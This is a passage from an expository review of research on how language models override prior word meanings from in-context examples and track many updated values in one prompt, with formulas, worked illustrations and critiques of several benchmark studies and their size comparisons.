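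Neither increasing model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters nor step-by-step reasoning in the leading models of 2025 solved the problem. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100 percent when the prompt stated the layout. When asked to describe the layout behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the lenient marking didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places.

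When a user wants a model to adopt a new vocabulary, stating its structure outright is therefore safer than relying on the model to infer it from usage. A model that continues a text correctly may still fail to answer a question that depends on the same structure.

### Evidence as a running total

The S-shaped rise in accuracy has a possible explanation in probability theory. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, treats a model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, such as "these labels have their usual meanings" and "these labels are flipped". Bayes' rule says that the odds in favour of the new meaning, after some evidence, are its starting odds multiplied by how much better it explains the examples. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

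log-odds of the new meaning = b + γN^(1−α)

The prior, b, is the starting log-odds, which are negative when the model favours the old meaning. N is the number of examples, and γ sets how strongly they count. Earlier work had found that later examples add less evidence, so the total does not grow in proportion to N. The formula accounts for this with α, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the returns diminish.

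The full formula also has a term, a·m, for activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. Here m is the steering strength, so the term is zero when the model is only prompted.

The S-shape comes from converting log-odds into a probability:

P(new meaning) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Raising the log-odds from −4 to −3 lifts the probability from about 2 to 5 percent, which is easy to miss. Raising them by the same amount from −0.5 to +0.5 lifts it from 38 to 62 percent. Evidence can therefore build up steadily while the answers barely change at first and then change quickly.

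The model switches when the log-odds reach zero. Without steering, this takes N* examples:

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The switch then takes 16 examples. If b were −8, it would take 64, so doubling the strength of the prior would quadruple the number of examples needed. A model with a moderately stronger prior could therefore seem unable to switch in a short experiment.

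Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on personas. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions about attitudes, answered as a narcissist or a moral nihilist might, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. For the switching point N*, the correlation was 0.97 in both Llama and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also predicted the probabilities for financial news with flipped sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96.

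These fits are impressive, but the predictions were a limited test of the formula. The researchers fitted it to prompts at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others, for the same persona and model. They didn't predict the switching point for a new word or a model of another size. They also fitted averages over many prompts, so the formula may describe a single prompt much less well.

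A good fit doesn't show that the model is doing Bayesian inference either. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a similar Bayesian formula with three alternatives on small models they had trained themselves. All four fitted the full data about equally well, with a logistic formula marginally best. The Bayesian formula was better at forecasting. When fitted to only the first 5 percent of each curve, it had a relative error of 4.9 percent on the rest, compared with 6.2 percent for an ordinary power law and 8.1 percent for the logistic formula.

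The weekday experiment is also hard to explain with only two hypotheses. If the calendar and the new ring were the only options, any probability that one lost would go to the other. But the calendar's influence seems to have dropped well before the new order took over, as if the model first ruled out the usual order and only later learned the new one. An account of remapping may need a third hypothesis for that stage, such as "some other, unidentified order".

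### When earlier examples delay the switch

The prior in this formula comes from training, but a prompt can create a similar obstacle by giving examples of one task and then switching to another. In *When Context Sticks* (2026), Rød, Streit and colleagues trained small transformers to predict a number from two input numbers. The answer was a weighted sum of the inputs in linear tasks and of their squares in quadratic tasks. The weights changed with every prompt, so the models had to infer them from the examples.

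Some test prompts contained up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, after which the model had to make a quadratic prediction. With no linear examples and more than two quadratic ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Linear examples at the start raised the error. More quadratic examples lowered it again, but each helped less than the last, and the error fell more slowly after many linear examples. The same happened when the tasks came in the opposite order.

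The one exception was that, in the model that recovered best, a few linear examples slightly reduced the error when hardly any quadratic ones followed. Rød and colleagues suggest that the linear examples nudged the model towards quadratic functions with smaller weights, which are safer guesses when there is little other evidence.

Training order strongly affected how well models recovered when the examples switched from linear to quadratic. Models trained on linear tasks and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Models trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least, and those that started with linear tasks and then moved to a mixture were in between. But the models that recovered fastest did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear, probably because they had partly forgotten the linear task. Their quick recovery may therefore have come from a preference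 for quadratic functions rather than a general ability to change tasks.

None of these models was trained on prompts that contained a switch. Language models may cope better, because their training documents often change topics and conventions partway through. The switching experiments also used only one model size. They still show that the number of examples a model needs depends on what came earlier in the prompt as well as on what it learned in training.

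### How size could help and hurt

A simplified version of the running total can show how larger models might do worse on short prompts and better on long ones. This is an illustration with invented numbers:

margin = k × e − p

Here k is the number of examples, e is the evidence the model takes from each example, and p is the strength of its prior for the old meaning. A positive margin favours the new meaning. Suppose a small model has e = 0.2 and p = 2, while a large one has e = 1 and p = 4. The large model starts with a preference for the old meaning that is twice as strong, but it learns five times as much from each example.

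| Examples (k) | Small model's margin | Large model's margin | Small model's probability of the new meaning | Large model's probability of the new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −3 | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | −1.6 | −2 | 17% | 12% |
| 4 | −1.2 | 0 | 23% | 50% |
| 8 | −0.4 | +4 | 40% | 98% |
| 16 | +1.2 | +12 | 77% | over 99.9% |

After one example, the large model does worse than the small one, with a margin of −3 compared with −1.8. After eight, it does much better, with a margin of +4 compared with −0.4. Their margins cross at 2.5 examples. An experiment on these two models would therefore show inverse scaling if it used one example, but would show override improving with size if it used eight.

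No experiment described so far has established these values, but a few results suggest that p is smaller relative to e in larger models. On the redefined-symbol task, one solved example helped the largest PaLM model far more than the 8B model, although the example also showed what kind of answer to give. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. These results don't show whether the larger models had weaker priors or the examples counted for more.

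This illustration is simplified. A definition states a whole rule at once, so it isn't equivalent to one labelled example, and k = 1 only loosely represents a short prompt. In practice, each additional example also adds less evidence than the one before. And if e and p both rise steadily with size, the formula doesn't by itself explain why the 4B Gemma model overrode old labels less than both the 1B and 12B versions. For that, the prior would have to grow faster than the evidence from 1B to 4B, then more slowly from 4B to 12B.

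### Measurements that would test this

A fair test would use several sizes of base model from one family, trained on the same data. For each model, the experimenter would measure the margin with no examples to estimate p, then with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples to see how much each one adds. Later examples will probably add less than earlier ones, so it would be better to fit γ and α than to assume a straight line.

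Neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar" would provide a separate estimate of e. If that estimate minus the prior did not predict the margin with flipped labels, simple addition would be the wrong model. The tests should also use many different words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design for graph tracing, with three model sizes and a new assignment of words to the grid in each of 200 trials.

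Arora and colleagues already provide a way to separate the two quantities. Their formula contains the prior probabilities of the competing tasks, ρ⁺ for the one in the examples and ρ⁻ for the alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that each gives to an example, and K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. After n examples, the log-odds are:

K × n × log(P⁺ / P⁻) − log(ρ⁻ / ρ⁺)

This formula has the same form as the illustration, with e = K log(P⁺/P⁻) and p = log(ρ⁻/ρ⁺). When Arora and colleagues fitted it to their small models, K rose as each example got longer, especially in the larger models. That is some evidence that larger models learn more from a long example. But the largest model had only 114 million parameters. The training data also favoured no task over the others, so the models had no strong prior that could have grown with size.

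Sharper probabilities could make a larger model misleadingly seem to go from worse to better as examples are added. If it doubled both e and p, its margin would be more negative than the smaller model's on short prompts and more positive on long ones. But both models would switch to the new meaning after the same number of examples, and their lines would cross at a margin of zero. In the illustration, by contrast, the lines cross at −1.5, and the large model switches after 4 examples instead of 10. Experimenters should therefore compare switching points (p/e in the simple formula) as well as margins.

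In Gao and Gao's measurements on Qwen3 base models with twelve examples, both the examples and the words' usual meanings influenced the 8B model more than the 0.6B model. If the influence of the examples grows in proportion to their number and the influence of the usual meanings stays fixed, these figures imply that the 8B model should follow flipped labels less than the 0.6B model until the prompt has about seven examples, and more after that. Both assumptions are doubtful, since examples may also strengthen or weaken the influence of the usual meanings. Repeating the experiment with two, four, six, eight and ten examples would show whether this reversal happens at all.

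## What happens when many assignments compete in one context

In the experiments with flipped labels and word grids, a longer prompt gave the model more evidence for one new meaning. But in a patient's chart, or a contract amended several times, the same name takes one value after another, so a longer prompt mostly adds outdated values. A model that handles a single redefinition well might still lose track of the tenth or the hundredth. Two large studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models do better.

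### Each doubling of updates costs about the same

Wang and Sun's stream of updates has 46 keys, each the name of a category with 400 possible values. Every key receives the same number of updates, from 3 to 400, in random order, except that no key is updated twice in a row. Accuracy is the share of the 46 current values that the model gets right.

Finding the answers should be easy, because the correct value is always the last one given for its key. Accuracy still fell as updates accumulated, roughly in line with the logarithm of their number:

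accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per key)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. Each doubling of the number of updates lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 3 to 6 lowers it about as much as going from 200 to 400. The decline continues until accuracy reaches zero. One possible reason for the decline is that the outdated values together draw attention away from the current one.

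Accuracy fell most steeply in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Models with 50 to 150 billion parameters and models with more than 150 billion both started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates per key, the models above 150 billion still did relatively well, while all but one of the 50-to-150-billion models had fallen to zero. Falling to zero is a breakdown, whereas the familiar words in Wang's glossary prompts usually only reduced the margin.

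The dataset page for *PI-LLM Bench*, released under the name giantfish-fly, puts human accuracy on the task above 99 percent, but Wang and Sun's paper reports no experiment with people. It relies on earlier memory research, in which people's recall of the latest item levels off as outdated items accumulate.

### Separating competition from length

More updates also make the prompt longer, and models may do worse with long prompts. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the text at 46 keys with either 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100 percent when it had to report two keys and less than 5 percent when it had to report all 46. The curves looked almost the same as when the text itself contained more keys, so length can't be the main cause.

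This control has a weakness, though. Each key has the same number of outdated values whether the model reports two keys or 46. Only the number of questions changes, and a model may do badly at answering 46 questions in one reply for reasons unrelated to outdated values.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested this more directly. They asked about only one variable and compared prompts that gave it many values with prompts of equal length that gave it one. In 320-line prompts with 64 outdated values, Qwen2.5-72B got 11 of 50 questions wrong and GPT-4o got 7. When the variable had only one value, both models answered every question correctly. Competing values therefore cause errors even when each prompt asks about only one variable.

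Wang and Sun also tested longer values, made by joining words, as in "PollockCityscapeCubism". With 20 updates per key, every model scored below 40 percent once values reached ten words, and nearly all scored close to zero at forty words. They conclude that more updates, more keys and longer values all use up the same limited resource, which they compare to human working memory, where people hold and update a small amount of information for a short time.

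The result for longer values has a simpler explanation. An answer counts as correct only if the whole string is exact. If a model reproduced each word correctly 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get about 35 percent of ten-word values right and about 1.5 percent of forty-word values. Copying errors could produce most of this decline without any competition from outdated values.

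The order of the updates changed how accuracy fell as their number grew. When all the updates to one key came in a block before the next key's block, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates, then dropped abruptly to near zero. For larger models in the same family, the drop came after more updates. According to the giantfish-fly page, most models with fewer than about 600 billion parameters confuse old and current values after 50 to 100 updates per key.

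The abrupt threshold looks like a fixed capacity running out, but distance from the question may also contribute to the collapse, because presenting the updates in blocks changes where the answers appear in the prompt. In a shuffled stream, the last value of most keys is near the end of the prompt, whereas in the block format, 45 other blocks follow the last value of the first key.

### Which wrong value comes back

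With few updates, the wrong answers in Wang and Sun's tests were mostly values that came just before the current one. As updates increased, the wrong answers came from further back. With the most updates, models often returned one of the key's earliest values or a word that had never appeared in the prompt. Wang and Sun compared this last stage to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. In a later version of the paper, they leave open whether the change is abrupt or gradual.

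Other studies agree that models usually return an outdated value of the right key, but they disagree about which one. Guo and colleagues found that models tended to return recent values. When Qwen2.5-7B returned one of eight outdated values, it was the most recent one 44 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance. Chattaraj and Raj found that the wrong values returned at the lightest load came mostly from early in the stream. Wang and Sun's pattern could explain recent values at light loads and early values at heavy loads, but not early values at the lightest load.

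The studies also differ on how often models invent answers. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers to questions about the latest value. In 56.1 percent, the model gave another value of the same key, and in 42.5 percent it gave no value. Only 0.2 percent were words that weren't in the prompt. A user would rarely notice these failures, because more than 97 percent of the wrong answers in the study gave no sign of uncertainty.

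### Telling a model to forget

People can set aside outdated information when told to. Wang and Sun tried to get the same effect in models by inserting instructions into the stream to forget all previous updates to a key, instructions to pay close attention to what followed, or announcements that a new session was starting. None helped much. At 100 updates, the instruction to forget changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. In many of the remaining errors, the model answered with a value from just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to it.

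In another prompt, the model had to identify which part of the text mattered before giving the values. Models correctly identified the end, but this didn't improve their answers.

Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the model answers, and the user starts a new task with the remaining updates. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. The reset came 120 updates before the end. If that number counts updates to all 46 keys, fewer than three per key remained on average, so a model that ignored everything before the reset should have done about as well as at the lightest load. The reset therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the old values without eliminating it. It would also be a poor solution for a user who still needs the earlier values.

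Mentioning an outdated value can cause errors even when the text says it is outdated. Guo and colleagues added a sentence to each of 600 dialogues saying that a value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B returned an outdated value in 14.8 percent of the dialogues when this sentence was far from the question and in 36.7 percent when it was near. GPT-4o never did. Telling a weaker model to forget something may therefore make the model more likely to use it, while a stronger model follows the instruction.

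### Wang and Sun's evidence that size helps

To compare models, Wang and Sun calculated an Interference Endurance Score for each. This is the area under the curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of updates, so a model that stays accurate through more updates scores higher. They then tested whether a model's size class or the length of its context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in) predicted its score.

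Across 30 models, size class predicted endurance (p = 0.005) and context length did not (p = 0.886). Together they explained 26.1 percent of the variation between models (R² = 0.261). In a second analysis of 19 models with similar context windows, size class and endurance had a rank correlation of 0.673. The paper reports this number as the squared correlation, but the reported p-value of 0.0016 fits only if 0.673 is the correlation itself, which would make the squared correlation about 0.45.

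Wang and Sun describe the 30 models as open, which is doubtful. The list in the later version of the paper contains exactly 30 models without extended reasoning, and only 19 of them have open weights. The other 11 include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers don't publish model sizes. If these are the models in the regression, the size classes of more than a third of them are guesses.

Comparing models within a family avoids some of this uncertainty. The later version also lists 35 models, apparently in order of endurance. Llama 3.1 rises from 30th place with 8 billion parameters to 21st with 70 billion and 12th with 405 billion. Qwen3 rises from 35th with 0.6 billion to 24th with 8 billion, but then falls to 25th with 14 billion and 28th with 32 billion, just behind the 4-billion model. So a larger model in the same family usually did better, though not always.

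Mixture-of-experts models did no better than dense ones (which use all their weights for every token) of similar total size, and often did worse. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total but performed about as well as the dense Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Wang and Sun suggest that the number of active parameters, those used for each token, matters more than the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because Scout and Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick, with 400 billion in total, ranks 11th on the list and Scout 33rd.

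### Asking for the first value as well as the last

Chattaraj and Raj also used 46 categories, with 3 to 300 values each. Their questions about the latest value measure proactive interference, and those about the first value measure retroactive interference.

Models recalled the first value far better than the latest one, and every model scored higher on it overall. Across 39 models, average accuracy on the first value was still 96 percent with 50 values per category, but fell to 73 percent with 100 and 25 percent with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent at the lightest load to 3 percent at the heaviest. People in comparable experiments, by contrast, usually lose the older association more easily.

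The overall scores work like Wang and Sun's, with a maximum of about 188. Model size explained 49 percent of the variation in scores for recalling the first value but only 6 percent for the last, which was not statistically significant. Context length again made no difference. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that the two kinds of recall depend on different mechanisms, and that adding parameters protects early values without helping a model select the latest one.

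OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 186.4 for recalling the first value, the joint highest, but only 22.0 for the last. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for the first and 170.3 for the last. Across all 39 models, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.21, so a model's recall of the first value is a weak predictor of its recall of the last.

The types of error also differed, though less sharply than the scores. When asked for the first value, models gave no value in 50.8 percent of their errors and another value of the same key in 46.0 percent. When asked for the last value, they gave another value of the same key more often than no value.

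When the test was repeated with fresh words, accuracy on the first value was fairly stable across sessions. With 200 or more values per category, though, accuracy on the last value was over 85 percent in some sessions and under 5 percent in others, so an average across sessions may not describe any of them.

Chattaraj and Raj interpret these swings as a sign that attention has to select either early or recent values. But a session covers dozens of categories, and if the old and new values of each category competed separately, successes and failures would largely average out and most sessions would score in the middle. Something probably affects the whole reply. For example, the model might apply the wrong rule to every category or produce a reply that the scoring program can't read.

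### Why the two studies disagree

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that size mattered less in their study because they tested a wider range of models, including more mixture-of-experts models. They also included reasoning models, which may be a bigger reason, since several of these have a very large estimated size but a low score for the last value. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their regression because the models took more than 200 seconds per task and most of the tests never finished.

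Recalculating from Chattaraj and Raj's published scores, with model size on a logarithmic scale, reproduces their R² of 0.06 for the last value. Leaving out the six models they class as reasoning models raises it to about 0.15. Also leaving out GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which they class as standard models but which also reason before answering, raises it to about 0.28, close to Wang and Sun's figure. On the remaining 30 models, the R² for the first value falls from 0.49 to about 0.40.

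Dropping nine models makes the two samples more alike and removes most of the contrast between first and last values, so the claim that size helps only with the first value depends heavily on those models. However, dropping models after seeing the results is a weak way to establish an effect.

Many of the model sizes are also implausible. Chattaraj and Raj assign 2,500 billion parameters to all three GPT-5 models, including GPT-5 nano, and 1,760 billion to all three GPT-4.1 models. They also list DeepSeek-R1 as dense, although it is a mixture-of-experts model. When they replaced total parameters with estimates of active parameters, the R² for the first value dropped to 0.30. They don't report the equivalent R² for the last value, which is the one in dispute.

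The dense Llama models have published sizes, and they suggest a different conclusion from the full sample:

| Llama model | Score for first value | Score for last value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |
| 3.2, 3B | 113.6 | 16.8 |
| 3.1, 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| 3.2, 11B | 138.4 | 47.6 |
| 3.1, 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| 3.3, 70B | 138.7 | 100.3 |
| 3.2, 90B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| 3.1, 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |

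Up to 70 billion parameters, model size affects the score for the last value much more than the score for the first. The 405B model breaks this pattern with a drop in score, but it did better than the 70B model in Wang and Sun's study, so the drop may not be reliable.

Differences between companies can hide an effect like this. All seven Claude models scored above 120 for the last value, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Chattaraj and Raj estimate at 10 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B scored less than half that. Even if the estimate for Haiku is far too low, training or architecture must account for much of the gap.

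Some results look like measurement errors. Llama 3.2 3B recalled the first value 0 percent of the time with three values per category and 76 percent of the time with 300. A model is unlikely to improve that much as the task gets harder, so the program that read its answers probably failed at the lightest load. GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score for the first value, but at the heaviest load GPT-5's accuracy was 38 percent and o1's was 100 percent. That gap alone should have made GPT-5's overall score about 5 points lower than o1's.

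The low score for o1 on the last value is also suspicious. If the six test points are joined by straight lines, a model that got everything right with three values per category and nothing right with ten or more would score exactly 22.0. OpenAI's o4-mini has the same score. It would be strange for o1 to fail completely with ten values and still find the first of 300 without a mistake. Replies that were cut off or that the program misread could produce the same result. The contrast with Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore partly reflect how the two models write their answers.

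Overall, the evidence suggests that larger models are moderately better at giving the latest value, with large differences between model families. Guo and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5 fit this pattern. The 7B model answered only about half of the questions correctly in 20-line prompts with eight outdated values, while the 72B model answered 78 percent correctly in much longer prompts with 64 outdated values. The 72B model still made the same kind of mistake as the 7B model, and all of its wrong answers were outdated values.

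### Newer models

Reasoning mostly didn't help in Wang and Sun's tests, which they finished in May 2025. They compared four reasoning models with counterparts that lack extended reasoning, and only one did better than its counterpart. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 beyond 12 updates per key. Some of the reasoning models ran out of room for their answers at around 100 updates.

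More recent models can do much better. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in which an identifier, such as a meeting room or a storage bin, receives 256 outdated values and then a current one. A later message mentions one of the outdated values and labels it obsolete.

| Model | Current value | Outdated value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one sentence of reasoning | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-4o, one sentence of reasoning | 4 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
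| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long reasoning | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5, long reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long reasoning | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The newer models' success shows that language models don't inevitably fail after a few hundred updates. But they had to report only one value, and Wang and Sun had already found that reporting the values of two keys is far easier than reporting 46. Their dataset page lists GPT-5 among the models that fail the full test. The newer models also differ from GPT-4o in training and in how long they reason, so we can't tell how much size contributed to their success.

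Strong models still fail when the updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what was in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's replies hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots. To answer from the log, the model has to follow each item through many moves as well as ignore old values, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

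Some researchers think the solution is to change the model's architecture. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) notes that standard attention has no mechanism for excluding outdated entries and proposes one modelled on memory consolidation during sleep.

### How far this applies to redefined words

Updating a key resembles redefining a word, because one cue has several possible answers and only one is right. The tasks differ because training gives a model no strong reason to prefer any of the competing values, and the key keeps its ordinary meaning throughout. A model can answer by finding and copying the right entry, without interpreting any word in a new way. Resistance to outdated values therefore shows how well a model keeps assignments in a prompt apart, but is little evidence of whether it can override a strong prior. A contract that amends its own definition of "Trademarks" several times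 would test both.

A closer test of simultaneous redefinitions would give a model many new facts or rules that contradict what it learned in training. *In-Context Alignment at Scale* (Madan and Subramanian, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a similar test. It used questions about invented news events and a set of artificial rules that a model had to follow to answer correctly. Larger models generally took in the new information better, but their accuracy also fell as the number of new facts grew.

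A rule's position in the prompt had little effect overall, but when the rules were similar to one another, models followed those at the beginning and end more reliably. The models also relied on superficial cues and did poorly when a question required inference. Some of their success may therefore have come from matching words in the question to words in the prompt, which would not be enough to use a redefined word correctly in a new sentence.

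## Why overlap and selection limit recall

A model might lose track of "visual art" after dozens of updates because its internal vectors for different assignments overlap, so looking up one also retrieves parts of the others. Or it might keep every assignment intact but select the wrong one. Chattaraj and Raj use both ideas to explain why size predicted recall of the first value better than recall of the latest. They propose that extra parameters reduce overlap but don't improve selection. They call this explanation post hoc and did not test it, and simple mathematical models of overlap and selection suggest it can't be quite right.

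### Cross-talk between different keys

The simplest model of overlap is a linear associative memory, of a kind that Kohonen described in 1972. Each key k and each value v is a vector of length 1, and the whole memory is one grid of numbers, W. As *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, the memory stores a pair by adding the outer product of value and key, which is a grid containing every product of a number in v with a number in k:

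W_new = W_old + v kᵀ

Multiplying W by a key reads out its value. After K pairs, reading with key j gives:

W k_j = v_j + Σ (k_i · k_j) v_i

The sum covers every key except j, and it is the cross-talk. The dot product k_i · k_j is 1 when two keys are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. For random keys in d dimensions, its average square is 1/d. The unwanted terms add up like noise, so their typical combined length is:

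cross-talk ≈ √((K − 1) / d)

The correct value has a length of 1. With 46 keys, as in Wang and Sun's test, the cross-talk is 0.84 at d = 64 and 0.21 at d = 1,024.

More dimensions therefore help, but their number grows slowly as parameters are added. If the number of layers stays fixed, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. A hundredfold increase in parameters then gives ten times the dimensions and cuts the cross-talk by a factor of about three.

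In this simplified model, a cross-talk of 0.84 is not a serious problem for 46 keys with one value each, because the noise spreads over many directions and only a little of it points towards any particular wrong value. If the values were random too, a program that chose whichever of the 46 stored values was closest to the output would be wrong well under 1 percent of the time, even at d = 64.

### More features than dimensions

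The same geometry appears inside language models under the name superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions at most. When ν vectors of length 1 share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by:

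κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 50,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, this is 0.031, about the same as the typical overlap between random vectors. Therefore, even a perfect arrangement couldn't make the average overlap much smaller than a random arrangement does.

Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress data and recover it, and adjusted a training setting to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network kept only the most frequent features, and how much extra width helped depended on how common the remaining features were. With strong superposition, it kept all the features but they overlapped, and its error fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open language models matched this second pattern.

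Overlap is therefore a plausible reason larger models predict text better. But the small network has no attention and no assignments that change, so it can't show that overlap limits recall of updates.

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests a closer case, in which prompts give each of several entities one fixed value. It measures capacity as the number of assignments at which recall falls halfway to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with parameter count to the power 0.82. In a coarser test that included larger models, capacity stayed nearly constant in the Pythia family from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

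Across 29 models, those whose entity vectors overlapped more held fewer assignments (a correlation of −0.52), but within a model, overlap hardly predicted which answers would be wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha scored predictions of these errors on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based only on an entity's position in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84 in seven models, and adding overlap raised the score by less than 0.005. When a model gave a wrong value, that value belonged to the most overlapping entity no more often than by chance.

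The overlap figures are also uncertain. In most of the models that the researchers could recheck, the raw vectors mainly encoded position, and their average squared overlap was between 0.84 and 1. Subtracting the part that encodes position reduced it to below 0.01. The figures in the 29-model comparison fall between these extremes, with medians of 0.388 for older models and 0.183 for newer ones. The script that produced them no longer exists. The correlation may partly reflect how models encode position.

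The model's representation of position may itself be blurred. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), internal vectors for the first and last entities in a list were easy to tell apart, while those for the middle entities overlapped substantially. The overlap depended much more on the number of entities than on the length of the text.

### Why extra dimensions don't separate old values from new

Suppose "visual art" is paired with Braque, then Pollock, then seascape. The key is the same vector each time, so its dot product with itself is 1 in any number of dimensions. The linear memory therefore returns all three values at full strength, without indicating which came last. Guo and colleagues prove that a system without information about order picks the latest of n values 1/n of the time.

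This is a problem for Chattaraj and Raj's explanation. The first and latest values both share their key with every other value, so extra dimensions can't keep later values from interfering with the first unless the model also uses those dimensions to record order.

The errors also suggest that confusion between keys is a minor problem. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, only 0.7 percent of the errors in recalling the latest value were values of a different key. In Guo and colleagues' simplest task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable.

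A standard transformer doesn't add its assignments together in one grid. It keeps separate key and value vectors for every position, in what engineers call the KV cache, and uses attention to choose among them. Suppose that n entries share a key, that the old ones all get the same attention score, and that the latest scores higher by an advantage m. Attention converts these scores into weights with a softmax, so the latest entry's weight is:

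weight = e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

The weight reaches one half when m = ln(n − 1), which is 1.10 for 4 entries and 5.99 for 400. The required advantage grows slowly, but any fixed advantage eventually becomes too small as entries are added, even though the latest entry has not changed. Guo and colleagues prove a more general version in which the old scores can differ.

Appearing later in the text doesn't guarantee the current value an advantage over the old one. Many transformers mark position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, which can make scores rise and fall with distance. One example from Guo and colleagues uses a single rotation that repeats every 10 positions. When the current value is 1 position back and the old value is 5 back, the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. Moving both values 5 positions further back reverses these odds.

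A model can learn to do better than this, and a larger one may learn more easily. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes how models answer questions about boxes whose contents are swapped. The models appear to change an internal identifier that links a box to an object. When the researchers altered this identifier, attention moved to the corresponding object. With such identifiers, successive assignments no longer have to share the same key.

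### How single failures could add up to a straight line

In Wang and Sun's tests, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. *Learning to Forget* attributes this to attention spreading evenly over n entries, giving a 1/n chance of a correct answer. But then the logarithm of accuracy would fall linearly, not accuracy itself. Accuracy would also be 33 percent with three values per key, where many models are nearly perfect.

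A spread of advantages fits better. Suppose that m varies evenly between a and b across the 46 keys, and that the model gets a key right whenever its latest value has more than half the weight. Accuracy is then the share of keys whose advantage exceeds ln(n − 1):

accuracy = (b − ln(n − 1)) / (b − a)

This holds while ln(n − 1) is between a and b. ln(n − 1) is close to ln n except at very small n, so the line is almost straight. The table uses invented ranges for a small and a large model.

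| Entries per key | Advantage needed for half the weight | Weight of latest value if m = 3 | Small model's accuracy (m from 1 to 6) | Large model's accuracy (m from 1 to 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 2.94 | 51% | 61% | 81% |
| 100 | 4.60 | 17% | 28% | 64% |
| 400 | 5.99 | 5% | under 1% | 50% |

Each time the number of entries doubles, accuracy falls by about 14 percentage points for the small model and about 7 for the large one, which resembles the gentler decline in larger models. This account might also explain why accuracy dropped abruptly when each key's updates came in a single block. If every key had the same advantage, all keys would fail at the same point, n = 1 + e^m. In blocks, each key's latest value directly follows its previous one, which may make the advantages more alike.

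However, the fit is weak evidence, because only an even spread gives a line this straight. A bell-shaped spread would give an S-shaped curve. The model also gives all the old values equal scores, which predicts that wrong answers will be scattered evenly among them, but at light loads they cluster. Competition within a key can't explain why language models do worse when asked about 46 keys than about two in the same text. Cross-talk doesn't explain it either, since the stored assignments are the same. Neither derivation includes a prior from training, so they are of little use for predicting how a model handles a glossary that redefines "doctor" once.

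### What measurements inside models show

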